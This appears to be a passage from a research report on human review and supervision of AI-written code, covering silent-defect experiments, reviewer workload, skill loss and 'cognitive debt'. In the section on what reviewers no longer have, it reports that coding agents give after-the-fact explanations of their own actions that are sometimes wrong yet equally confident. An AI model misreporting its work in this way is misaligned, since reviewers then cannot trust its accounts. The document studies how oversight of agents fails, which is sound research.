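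Reviewers find it hard to judge whether a change does what is needed. Developers at Microsoft told Bacchelli and Bird that the most difficult part of a review was understanding the reason for the change. At Google, reviews went wrong when a reviewer didn't know whether a change was an urgent fix or an optional improvement. A reviewer without independent knowledge of the users or the business can only compare the code with the author's account of its purpose.

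A reviewer has one advantage over the author in judging whether engineers could repair or change the code later. The author already understands the code and may not notice that it is obscure. A reviewer who can't follow it has found a problem that the next maintainer would also have, and the author can fix it while he still remembers what he meant.

Reviewing also prepares her to maintain the code, but nobody has measured how well. Sadowski and colleagues counted the files that Google's engineers had seen, and the total was clearly larger when it included files they had only reviewed. But a reviewer may read only a couple of dozen changed lines in a file, with the author available to explain them. None of these researchers asked reviewers to repair code that they had only reviewed, so we don't know how much five reviews of the refund job would help an engineer who had to fix it at two in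 the morning.

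## Checking code that an AI agent wrote

A reviewer at Microsoft or Google who didn't understand a change could ask the colleague who wrote it. Much new code no longer has a human author to ask. Google said in April 2026 that AI wrote 75% of its new code. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The shares were much lower in 2025, when Google and Microsoft both put theirs at over 20%, according to *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026).

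The companies worked out these figures themselves, and they benefit from high figures because they sell coding tools. The shares are also hard to compare, because a company could count a line as AI-written when a tool only finished what a developer had begun to type.

Outside researchers have found both higher and lower shares. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company that had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored by April 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests in the open repositories of AI developers and similar organisations by the end of the period it covers. That figure is a minimum, because AI often leaves no trace.

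### What the reviewer no longer has

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to sort 3,100 blog articles and forum threads about code review. Programmers in these posts complain that agents produce more code than anyone can review, that the code looks polished even when it is wrong, and that nobody can explain the reasons behind it. The paper presents these opinions as claims for others to test. Some come from companies with a product to sell, and AI may have written some of the posts.

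When an agent writes code, the reasons behind it are often missing, and this matters most for tacit knowledge. A colleague who adds a retry to a refund job has a reason, even if it is a bad one, and may remember a phone call with the bank that she never wrote down. A developer who gives the same task to an agent can say why she wanted the change, but often can't say why the code handles a lost reply the way it does, because she didn't make that decision.

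An engineer can ask the agent to explain its code, but the agent writes that explanation afterwards, and it may not describe what led to the code. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), one developer roughly estimated that his agent's explanations of its actions were wrong about 10% of the time, and said they sounded just as confident when they were wrong. People also invent reasons for what they have done, but a colleague can at least add facts from outside the repository.

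When a person doesn't understand a problem, their code often has clumsy names or inconsistent structure, which prompts an experienced reviewer to slow down. An agent's code can be tidy even when it is wrong, so reviewers lose this clue too. One of the programmers in Agarwal's collection said that "Plausible violations are harder to catch than obvious ones".

Some developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues in interviews that they felt they had to review the whole change again after each correction, because the agent might have altered other code while fixing the problem they mentioned.

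### The illusion of explanatory depth

A reviewer may also think she understands the code when she doesn't. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil used the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's tendency to think they know how things work in much more detail than they do. Participants rated their understanding of everyday devices, such as a zip or a flush toilet, and gave themselves lower ratings after writing out, step by step, how some of the devices work. The drop was smaller or absent for facts, such as capital cities, and procedures, such as baking biscuits, so participants weren't simply becoming less confident about everything.

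Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people confuse knowing what a part is for with knowing how it works. They also thought that when people look at a device, they mistake what they could work out from it for what they already know.

Well-named code makes both mistakes more likely. Suppose a reviewer sees one function that sends a refund and another that confirms it. She knows what each is for, and may feel that she also knows what happens when the bank's reply is lost. A fluent summary from the agent could strengthen that feeling. Rozenblit and Keil did not study programs, so applying their findings to code is an inference, but it suggests a quick check. Before approving the retry, the reviewer could write down, step by step, what happens to one refund when the reply goes missing. She would soon reach a step that depends on the bank and find that she can't fill it in.

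### An experiment with silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often people notice an agent's mistakes and how sure they are of their judgement. The 36 participants were aged 19 to 35 and knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions that a gym might need.

The researchers controlled what the agent produced. For two of the six tasks, its code was correct. For two others, the code passed the available checks but had a silent defect. For the remaining two, the code failed the checks, and a comment described the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. Halfway through, the researchers showed participants the results of their first three solutions.

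Participants readily noticed the visible failures, since they could not finish a task until the checks passed. They fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 attempts (39%).

Participants were almost as confident when they had missed the defect as when they had fixed it, so a manager would learn very little by asking a reviewer whether she is sure. In 34 of the 43 attempts that left the defect in place, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not.

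The success rate varied widely between tasks, while confidence barely moved.

| Task | Silent defect | Attempts that fixed it | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Left members out of their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's status | Used the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
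| Order the waiting list | Used a member's first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate labels | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Perhaps participants did best with the charges because everyone knows what a refund should do to a bill. This is a guess, since each task had only about a dozen attempts and the study did not test that explanation. Results varied across the six defects, so their 39% average is not a general rate at which people catch agents' errors.

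Participants usually did more than run the required checks, even when they missed a defect. They did so in 65 of the 71 attempts. In 23 attempts, they checked only in a general way, for example by running the supplied example again or asking the agent to review its own code. In 40, they examined a particular risk in the task, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of those 35 attempts, they didn't recognise the defect from the evidence. In four, they recognised it but failed to repair it, and in the remaining 26 they repaired it. Participants made two other successful repairs by less targeted means.

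The charges task shows why a general check fails. Rerunning the supplied example might not involve a refund, and a test with a cancelled charge would pass. A participant had to think to enter a charge and an equal refund and check whether the total came to zero, and coming up with that test took most of the effort.

Participants who rated themselves as better programmers fixed more of the silent defects. The six beginners fixed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers fixed 39%, and the seven advanced programmers still fixed only 57%. The beginner and advanced groups are small, and the self-ratings may be inaccurate. Practice in programming seems to have helped people judge the agent's work, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

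Successful participants also took longer, averaging 10.8 minutes against 5.8 for the others. They spent more of that time without typing, probably because they were reading or thinking. An employer who judged reviewers by visible activity could easily prefer the ones who miss defects. Although confidence was a poor guide, participants had some sense of how carefully they had worked. They rated their own thoroughness higher on tasks where they caught the defect than on tasks where they missed it.

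In the second round, participants fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28% in the first. They checked about as often as before but chose better checks and understood the results better. Some said that learning of an earlier failure had made them suspicious. That suspicion may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, and one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people faced the second situation, so the drop could easily have another cause.

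Dissanayake and colleagues used short exercises with little at stake, and one participant said he would have checked more if the task had been serious. Real reviewers may therefore do better. But the participants knew that the checks were incomplete, and the written brief listed every requirement for each function. The reviewer of the refund job has a harder task because nobody has told her the rule that the code breaks.

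The experiment also did not include code written by people for comparison. Participants might have missed just as many of the same mistakes if a colleague had made them. The 39% result shows that people often approve plausible code with a hidden fault, but not whether they do so more often when an agent wrote it.

### A trial of extending AI-assisted code

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) compared code written with and without an AI assistant, but they asked a different question, which was whether the AI-assisted code is harder for the next developer to change. The trial ran in late 2024 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers.

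In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned each developer in a new group one of these solutions to extend without AI. Borg and colleagues recorded how long the work took, how much of the code the tests covered and how productive the developers felt. They also scored the finished code from 1 to 10 with CodeHealth, a measure that deducts points for patterns known to make code hard to work with.

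In the first phase of one study, the median reduction in time for developers with AI assistants was 30.7%. Other developers then inherited the code, and there was no significant difference in time or code quality between those who received AI-assisted code and those who received code written without AI. The analysis suggested that any benefit of AI assistance for the next developer was small and very uncertain.

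The trial has weaknesses. For the first phase, the researchers chose people who already used AI assistants regularly and liked them to write with AI, rather than assigning people at random, so differences between the two groups of developers could have hidden an effect of the tool. Borg works for CodeScene, the company that makes CodeHealth. Finding no significant difference also does not show that the two kinds of code are equally easy to maintain.

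Still, the trial counts against the idea that AI-assisted code is generally a mess that nobody else can work with. It doesn't contradict *Looks Fine to Me*, because Borg and colleagues measured how easily developers could change code, while Dissanayake and colleagues measured whether people noticed that code broke a requirement. A developer can easily extend a program without noticing that it does the wrong thing. For example, someone could add a monthly report to the refund job in an afternoon, with clean code and good tests, and not notice that the job pays customers twice.

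Borg and colleagues note that their results predate the spread of coding agents, so the developers who wrote code in the first phase were still making decisions as they wrote it.

The new developers in both groups of the Java trial also worked from code that strangers had written, so they all lacked the author's unwritten knowledge. The trial therefore could not show how losing an author who could have answered questions affects the work. It showed only that the text of AI-assisted code was no harder to work with than the text of other code. This is mildly encouraging for engineers who inherit a system after its builders have left.

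### Review under a doubled workload

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, as measured by the number of pull requests merged per engineer. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they began to use AI, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

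The company reached its target in the tenth month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with further use. Pull requests also grew larger, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. But developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

He et al. found that most of the burden fell on reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests as before. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers were covering more changes than people, and the people who still reviewed increasingly approved changes without comment.

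A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have found nothing wrong, or may have barely looked. Faults that surfaced later might help distinguish the two. The rates at which developers reverted merged changes and later fixed them both stayed flat. This is the best evidence that the lighter review did little harm, and it counts against the view that human review is essential.

A flat reversal rate across twice as many changes still means roughly twice as many reversals. More importantly, people reverse a change only after they notice a fault, so silent defects like the retry in the refund job may not appear in these figures.

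Output rose mainly in newer repositories and barely rose in old ones. Tacit knowledge may be part of the reason. The company's oldest code dates from 2012, and much of what its engineers know about that code is probably not in the repository, which would make it harder for an agent to help. The researchers did not test this explanation. Other possible reasons are that old code is in a less convenient language or needs fewer new features.

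Automated reviewers don't fill the gap in knowledge, because they read the same repository as the agent that wrote the code. They also don't seem to solve the problem of having too much to review. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but the answers did not support the claim that AI review solves this problem. Developers may well turn to AI because they already have too much to review.

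Evidence from public repositories is less consistent. In Agarwal and colleagues' sample of GitHub projects, maintainers merged more than half of agents' pull requests without human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen toward the rate for human-written changes, about 14%. Teams may have learned to review agents' work. But Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study in which individual reviewers became less careful with agents' code over time.

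The disagreement is partly about who counts as a reviewer. Earlier research cited by Agarwal and colleagues found that, for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the developer who had started the agent was the only person who examined the change. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if she counts as an independent reviewer, but less if she counts as the author checking her own work. She is somewhere between the two, because she knows what she asked for but may be reading the code for the first time.

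*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and that the rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific people whose changes get little review may account for much of the gap.

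### Faults that stay in the code

Liu and colleagues looked at the code itself, which can show problems that got through review in a way that counts of reviews can't. They collected about 302,600 commits that carried an explicit sign of an AI tool, from more than 6,000 public repositories. They ran static analysis, which searches code for known bad patterns without running it, on the affected files before and after each commit. They attributed a problem to the AI if it was new and was on a line that the commit had changed. They then checked whether the problem was still there in the latest version of the repository.

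Liu and colleagues found 484,366 problems, of which 89.3% were "code smells", patterns that make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it wrong. The rest were errors in behaviour and security weaknesses. Depending on the tool, between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits introduced at least one problem, and those commits must have averaged at least ten problems each. Of the problems they tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version.

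In one example, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant in an Intel program but never defined the constant, which caused an error when the program ran. A maintainer fixed it three weeks later. A careful reader, or a test that ran that line, could have caught the error at once.

The survival figure is hard to interpret. A problem may disappear because someone noticed it, or because someone rewrote the file for another reason. Recent problems have also had less time to disappear. Liu and colleagues collected only commits with signs of AI, so the totals don't show whether people would have introduced fewer problems. Static analysis also doesn't account for how banks work, so it would have passed the retry in the refund job, which contains no bad pattern.

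### A calculation of reading capacity

Programmers often say that agents write faster than people can read. Liu and colleagues mention an extreme case, a compiler that Claude wrote in a public repository of Anthropic's, where it added nearly 500,000 lines in a few weeks. The number of people needed to read that much as it arrives is:

readers needed = lines added ÷ (lines read per hour × hours of reading per day × working days)

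Suppose that "a few weeks" means 15 working days. Suppose also that each reader manages 500 lines an hour, the fastest speed that guides to code review usually allow, for four hours a day. Then:

500,000 ÷ (500 × 4 × 15) = 16.7

The project would need 17 people who did little besides read code. At a more careful 200 lines an hour, it would need 42. One person reading at the faster speed would take 250 working days, or about a year. These estimates are somewhat high, because an agent often rewrites its own code, and someone who waited for the final version would have less to read.

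The figures are quite different for an ordinary company such as He's, where the code base grew by about 2.5 million lines over roughly 28 months. That growth doesn't count lines that replaced older ones, so suppose ten times as many lines, or 25 million, needed review. Reading them at 500 lines an hour would take 50,000 hours. Split among 400 engineers, a guess based on the company's "several hundred", that is about four and a half hours each per month.

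The tenfold allowance is also a guess, and the monthly average hides the surge towards the end. But even if the true figure were several times higher, the engineers would have had time to look over every line. Lack of reading time was therefore probably not the only reason that more and more approvals came without comment. An engineer reading 500 lines an hour may be able to notice a wrong condition, but she has no time to find out why the code is as it is, and if she has her own work to finish, she may not see the point of trying.

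### How developers supervise their agents

In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents at work. Twelve worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most delegated fairly small tasks. They rarely watched the agent while it ran and put their effort into preparing the task and reviewing the result.

Many found the review hard because they had not written the code. One wanted to make a very small change, such as the size of some text, and spent quite a while working out where it belonged. They coped by taking shortcuts:

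- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything that looked odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject, and trusted it more when a second agent agreed.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as sensible adaptations to an impossible workload, and they may be for a prototype. For code that handles money, the most worrying of the four is trusting the agent because the subject is unfamiliar, since the reviewer is then least able to spot a mistake. Agreement between two agents is weak evidence that the code is correct. If both have learned from similar code to resend a request after a timeout, both will approve the retry.

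The preparation developers do before an agent writes code is more promising. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects, then studied 102 online discussions. Many developers had moved much of their effort into planning. They wrote down what the agent must not change, argued over the design with one or more agents, and sometimes gave the agent a code outline to fill in. One said that writing the outline ensured he knew the code base's design.

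A developer who chose the structure, rejected alternatives and explained her choices has much of what Naur called the theory of the program, even though she typed none of the final text. This partly answers the complaint that nobody knows the reasons for an agent's code, but her theory covers only the decisions she made. One of Park's participants said that a plan can't capture everything he intends and that the agent guesses the rest. He looked for those guesses when he reviewed the result.

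Developers found other ways to stay familiar with the code. Some read it as the agent worked and discussed it with the agent, and some still wrote the difficult parts themselves because this forced them to understand the rest. Others recorded some of their tacit knowledge by adding lessons from each task to files of standing instructions for the agent.

Neither study measured whether these habits led to better judgements. Park and colleagues selected the discussions with the most material about supervision, which probably came from people who put more effort into it than most.

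### Whether anyone needs to read every line

Some programmers reply that reading every line was never necessary, since they have always relied on libraries and compilers whose code they never opened. Teams did not review everything people wrote either, as the 14% of human pull requests merged without review shows. One post in Agarwal's collection argues that "the goal isn't to put human eyes on all the code" and that attention should go where it matters. A developer in Dhanorkar's study went further, arguing that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they could treat the code as a black box and have the AI rewrite it whenever the requirements changed.

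The evidence supports much of this. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants made 26 of the 28 successful repairs after examining a particular risk, so choosing what to check mattered more than checking everything. At He's company, people scrutinised less, but the rate of reversed changes did not rise. A colleague could not have learned how the bank handles a repeated request even by reading every line of the refund job.

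The comparison with libraries only partly holds. A programmer can leave a popular library unread because other people wrote it, understand it and repair it, and because thousands of users would notice if it failed. Only one team uses an agent's change to the refund job, and possibly no one understands it. If that team doesn't read the change, it relies on its tests alone, and someone has to know which tests to write.

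Another developer in Dhanorkar's study read and approved every line himself, because colleagues made decisions in meetings that relied on his knowing exactly how the code worked. He needed to answer their questions and change the code later, and he could not have done that from test results. Nobody has yet tested whether teams that read all their agents' code repair it faster after a failure than teams that don't.

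Choosing where to look also takes knowledge. The participants who caught the ignored refunds had thought to enter one. A reviewer of the nightly job would have to think of a duplicate payment, and she is much more likely to if she has dealt with one before. A team that stops reading most of its code can still judge that code well as long as some members have this kind of experience, but they gained it largely by writing, breaking and repairing code themselves.

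## What delegation does to the supervisor's own skill

An engineer who hands her programming to an agent stops doing much of the work that taught her to judge code. Operators of chemical plants, power stations and aircraft faced this problem decades before programmers did. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the person left to monitor an automatic system may be unable to take over from it.

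### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge was writing about plants where a computer controls the process and an operator steps in when something goes wrong. Designers often automate because they consider operators unreliable, but they leave the operator whatever tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Her argument has four steps:

1. *Skill fades without use.* An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After a long time spent only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one.
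2. *Knowledge fades too.* People recall most easily what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and they retain little from classroom teaching without practice.
3. *The watcher doesn't know the plant's present state.* Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly has no time for this.
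4. *The operator takes over at the worst moment.* The process is usually misbehaving by then, so she needs more skill than normal.

Watching is also hard in itself. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't check each decision, only judge whether the results look acceptable.

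A company may not notice for years that its supervisors are losing skill. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. Since no one can simulate an unknown fault, operators would also need practice in solving unfamiliar problems. Those running the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they would rarely get to practise at work.

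In a 2017 tribute to Bainbridge's paper, also called *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch lists research it influenced on skill loss, complacency and related problems, and considers the problems still unresolved. He also says that a lack of manual practice contributed to one aviation accident. In the experiment he describes most clearly, which predates Bainbridge's paper, Wickens and Kessel found that people noticed a system's failures better when controlling it by hand than when monitoring automatic control. This supports what Bainbridge said about monitoring, but not her claim that skills fade over years.

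Bainbridge's argument only partly fits software. Programmers rarely have to act within seconds, and their work doesn't depend on fine control of a valve. But programmers who supervise an agent have a difficulty that Bainbridge's operators mostly didn't have, because the agent keeps changing the system. They can lose their understanding of that particular code as well as get out of practice at programming.

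### Learning a new library with and without AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether developers learn less when they use an AI assistant. The research was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, so the result did not suit the company's commercial interest.

The 52 participants, mostly professional or freelance developers, used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Shen and Tamkin were chiefly concerned about novices, but 29 participants had been coding for at least seven years and only four for three years or less.

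Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write a complete solution on request. Everyone got written instructions, web search and 35 minutes for two tasks. One was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the other was to write a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Participants then took a 14-question quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code, partly because developers can easily look up syntax.

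The developers who had used AI averaged roughly half the marks, and the others two thirds, a gap of 4.15 points out of 27. Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01), and it appeared at every level of coding experience. The gap was largest on the debugging questions, though Shen and Tamkin had not planned that comparison.

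The assistant didn't make developers significantly faster on average. Everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time on the second. But some people spent up to 11 minutes composing their questions.

Shen and Tamkin think that developers without AI learned more because they made more mistakes and had to fix them. The median number of errors was three without AI and one with it. Some errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so developers had to learn the concept to get past them. This explanation fits the way engineers learn a system by breaking and repairing it, but the experiment did not test it separately.

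The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
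| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The developers who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI and took about as long. The best score comes from only two people. Developers also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

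Developers who retyped the assistant's code scored no better than those who pasted it. This counts against advice in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026), a review of 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners. One source recommends that developers type out the code the agent suggests, to build a mental model "through muscle memory".

The session took about an hour. Shen and Tamkin told participants to work as fast as they could, which may have encouraged them to delegate, and participants had less reason to learn Trio than if their jobs depended on it. The study used a chat assistant and did not test coding agents, which Shen and Tamkin expect to reduce learning further because they require even less work from the developer.

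*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) measured how well students learned something new, so it can't show whether an engineer with ten years' experience loses her skill by delegating. On a coding task, students with AI scored 89% and those without scored 69%. On a quiz about the content, they scored 41% and 53% respectively, and two days later 39% and 52%. The students with AI had therefore learned less during the session, but they didn't forget any faster.

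*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) tested 354 people on fractions, which most adults have at least met at school. All of them worked through 12 problems, and some had an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it did worse and gave up more readily. But the others had just practised on 12 problems by themselves, so the gap may come from that practice and not from any loss of skill.

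Most evidence of skill loss among programmers is still self-reported. One source in Tavantzis's review gives a warning similar to Bainbridge's, that "supervising Claude requires the very coding skills that may atrophy from AI overuse".

### Cognitive debt

An engineer may keep her general skill and still lose track of the system she is responsible for. Software engineering researcher Margaret-Anne Storey calls a team's loss of shared understanding of its own system "cognitive debt". The name comes from "technical debt", the extra work that messy or hurried code creates later. Storey (2026) explains in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* that a team with clean code can still have cognitive debt, because nobody remembers why the code was written that way or can predict what a change will do.

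Storey's main example is a student team in an entrepreneurship course she taught. The students built a product quickly, but by the seventh or eighth week they could hardly make a simple change without breaking something unexpected. They blamed messy code. When she questioned them, she found that no one could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. In Naur's terms, they had lost the theory of the program.

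Storey also uses "intent debt" for goals, constraints and reasons that nobody has written down. While the refund engineer is still at the retailer, the rule against retries is intent debt, because she knows it but the repository doesn't contain it. If she leaves without telling anyone, the retailer has cognitive debt as well. Her colleagues can each know just part of the system, as long as somebody on the team knows each part that matters.

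Storey accepts that the problem is older than AI, since programmers have always copied solutions they didn't understand. But writing even bad code forces a person to work out some of what it does, which they may not have to do when they accept an agent's code. She argues that teams can now lose understanding much faster and that the loss is harder for them to notice.

The student team illustrates this but isn't strong evidence for it. Storey did not compare it with a team that worked without AI, and student projects also got stuck before AI existed. Some readers of her blog objected that cognitive debt is just poor engineering discipline, which good specifications and careful reviews would prevent. Storey agreed in principle, but replied that AI makes code so easy to produce that even disciplined teams have to slow down deliberately to keep up with it.

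### What would count as measuring it

Storey lists several warning signs of cognitive debt: developers are afraid to change the system, changes have surprising effects, newcomers take a long time to learn it, colleagues lose track of who knows what, or the project depends on only a few people (a low truck factor). All of these can have other causes. For example, developers may avoid changing a payment system they understand well because mistakes are expensive.

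Practitioners in Tavantzis's review suggest tracking how often a team's changes cause failures and how long the team takes to recover from failures. Both figures also depend on the quality of the code and the monitoring tools. One source proposes that every three months the team pick AI-written files that change often and test directly whether two engineers can explain each one.

Tavantzis and colleagues define cognitive debt as the gap between the understanding a team has and the understanding its work requires. Measuring it would require testing people on work they are likely to face. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) suggests asking for a change some time after the original AI session, to see whether any understanding has lasted. For the refund job, a tester could ask each team member what happens if the bank's reply gets lost, then run the case on the bank's trial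 system and compare. One correct answer might be enough if the rest of the team knew whom to ask.

Researchers would also have to decide whether the team could use its agent during the test. A test without the agent measures what the people know but is less like how they will work. A company could care about both kinds of test, since an agent might be unavailable during an emergency or might have caused it.

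Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured individual understanding among 35 students, academic staff and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java program alone and another with a chat model, and only read the description of a third task. The experimenters then planted errors, such as a reversed condition or a number shifted by one, in both programs and in an unfamiliar solution to the third task. They asked the participants, who did not know about this test beforehand, to find the errors.

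On average, participants worked 20% faster with code they had written themselves than with code they had generated with the model, and found 11% more of the errors. Those who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. The model had saved them time in writing the code, but they would lose some of that time if they later had to repair it.

The averages are modest, and each task involved a single function. We can't infer from these results how large the gap would be in a system of many thousands of lines, or after six months. A careful reader could also find the errors from the code and the task description, unlike the retry in the refund job.

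### Junior and senior engineers

Bainbridge's worry about later generations is easier to examine in software now that some engineers have never worked without AI. Feng and colleagues used their interviews with senior engineers to design a debugging exercise for ten juniors, each with at most a year of full-time experience. The juniors had 30 minutes to find three faults in an unfamiliar web application that hung without showing an error, and they could use the coding agent Cursor.

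Of the ten juniors, five fixed all three faults, three fixed two, one fixed one, and one fixed none. Most said afterwards that they had a limited understanding of the application. The group's average confidence in coding without AI fell from 3.9 to 3.3 out of 5. Seven rated their ability to evaluate AI's code at 4 after the exercise, compared with two before it; some had raised their rating to 4 and others had lowered it. If these ratings are accurate, several juniors felt able to judge code of a kind they doubted they could write.

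Five other senior engineers then read the juniors' code and the instructions they had given the agent. One described a "prompting spiral", in which a junior kept sending new requests without reading the results. Another said that juniors often told him something was broken without suggesting a cause. He feared that they were losing the habit of reading code and thinking critically about it.

The seniors also used agents, but in unfamiliar code several worked out what they expected first and then used the AI to confirm it. They said they had built this judgement by reading a great deal of code and by making mistakes, including serious ones. One thought a person had to take down a live database to learn not to do it.

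The juniors were aware of the risk. One avoided agents for some work out of concern about not being "faster next time", and several worried about their critical thinking. Others said that AI gave them time to work on more projects and discuss design with colleagues. The seniors also disagreed with one another. One welcomed AI because it would let juniors "create messes faster" and so learn from them sooner.

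Feng and colleagues' interviews show that senior engineers rely on experience they gained without AI when they supervise it. The researchers can't show that AI tools caused any weakness in juniors, because senior engineers complained about juniors long before coding agents existed, and the exercise was not given to juniors who worked without AI or to juniors from before AI.

### Whether the lost practice matters

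Programmers have given up other kinds of practice without much harm. Most no longer write assembly language because compilers do it for them, and few could now check a compiler's output by hand. One of Feng's senior engineers expected AI to continue this trend. Bainbridge's argument applies only where people still have to step in, and programmers almost never have to correct a compiler.

Agents may become reliable enough that engineers seldom need to fix ordinary coding errors. GPT-4o, the model in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, was already old when they published. But better agents reduce the need to find coding errors more than the need to notice wrong assumptions. Unlike a compiler, which starts from a program that states exactly what the computer must do, an agent usually starts from a request in ordinary language and fills the gaps with guesses. An agent that never made a coding error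 could still add the retry to the refund job.

Some skills may therefore be safe to lose. An engineer who forgets a library's exact syntax can ask for it, but she still needs to understand concepts, read code and trace failures to check an agent's work. Shen and Tamkin tested those skills, so their result matters for supervision. Several of Feng's seniors thought that seeing how a change affects the whole system would matter more than writing code. They may be right, but they learned to see this by writing and repairing the parts, and nobody yet knows whether a newcomer can learn it another way.

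Using AI can also build skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant modestly raised scores on later tests taken without AI, by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. People who asked for explanations gained the most, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

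This resembles the pattern in Shen and Tamkin's table, and again the participants had chosen how to use the tool. One trial in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a synthesis of randomised trials, is evidence against concluding from this pattern that an assistant should withhold answers. Unrestricted AI tutoring raised exam scores by 0.34 standard deviations, while restricted access produced a smaller gain that could have been chance.

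Delegation does not necessarily make people less skilled, but an engineer under pressure to finish has little reason to stop and ask for an explanation. Some researchers are trying to build that step into the tools.

### Tools that try to restore the learning

*Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a prototype in which team members create guided routes through a system, linking users' needs to design decisions, code and tests. AI suggests additions and flags stops that may be out of date, but people decide what belongs on the route and write the explanation. Storey leaves most of the work to people because she expects them to learn from it.

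Mehra, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Teach*, automate more of the teaching. Their system, SHIELD, comes from the consulting company Accenture and runs beside a coding agent in the developer's editor:

1. The coding agent records each change it makes, its reasons, the alternatives it considered and how confident it is.
2. SHIELD picks out the concepts involved and compares them with a map of what the developer already seems to know. At first, it can build this map from code she wrote herself.
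3. If a concept looks new to her and worth learning, SHIELD puts a question about it in a queue. She can answer whenever she likes, in her own words.
4. If her answer reveals a gap, SHIELD writes a short lesson based on the change the agent has just made.
5. After the lesson, it asks another question and updates the map.

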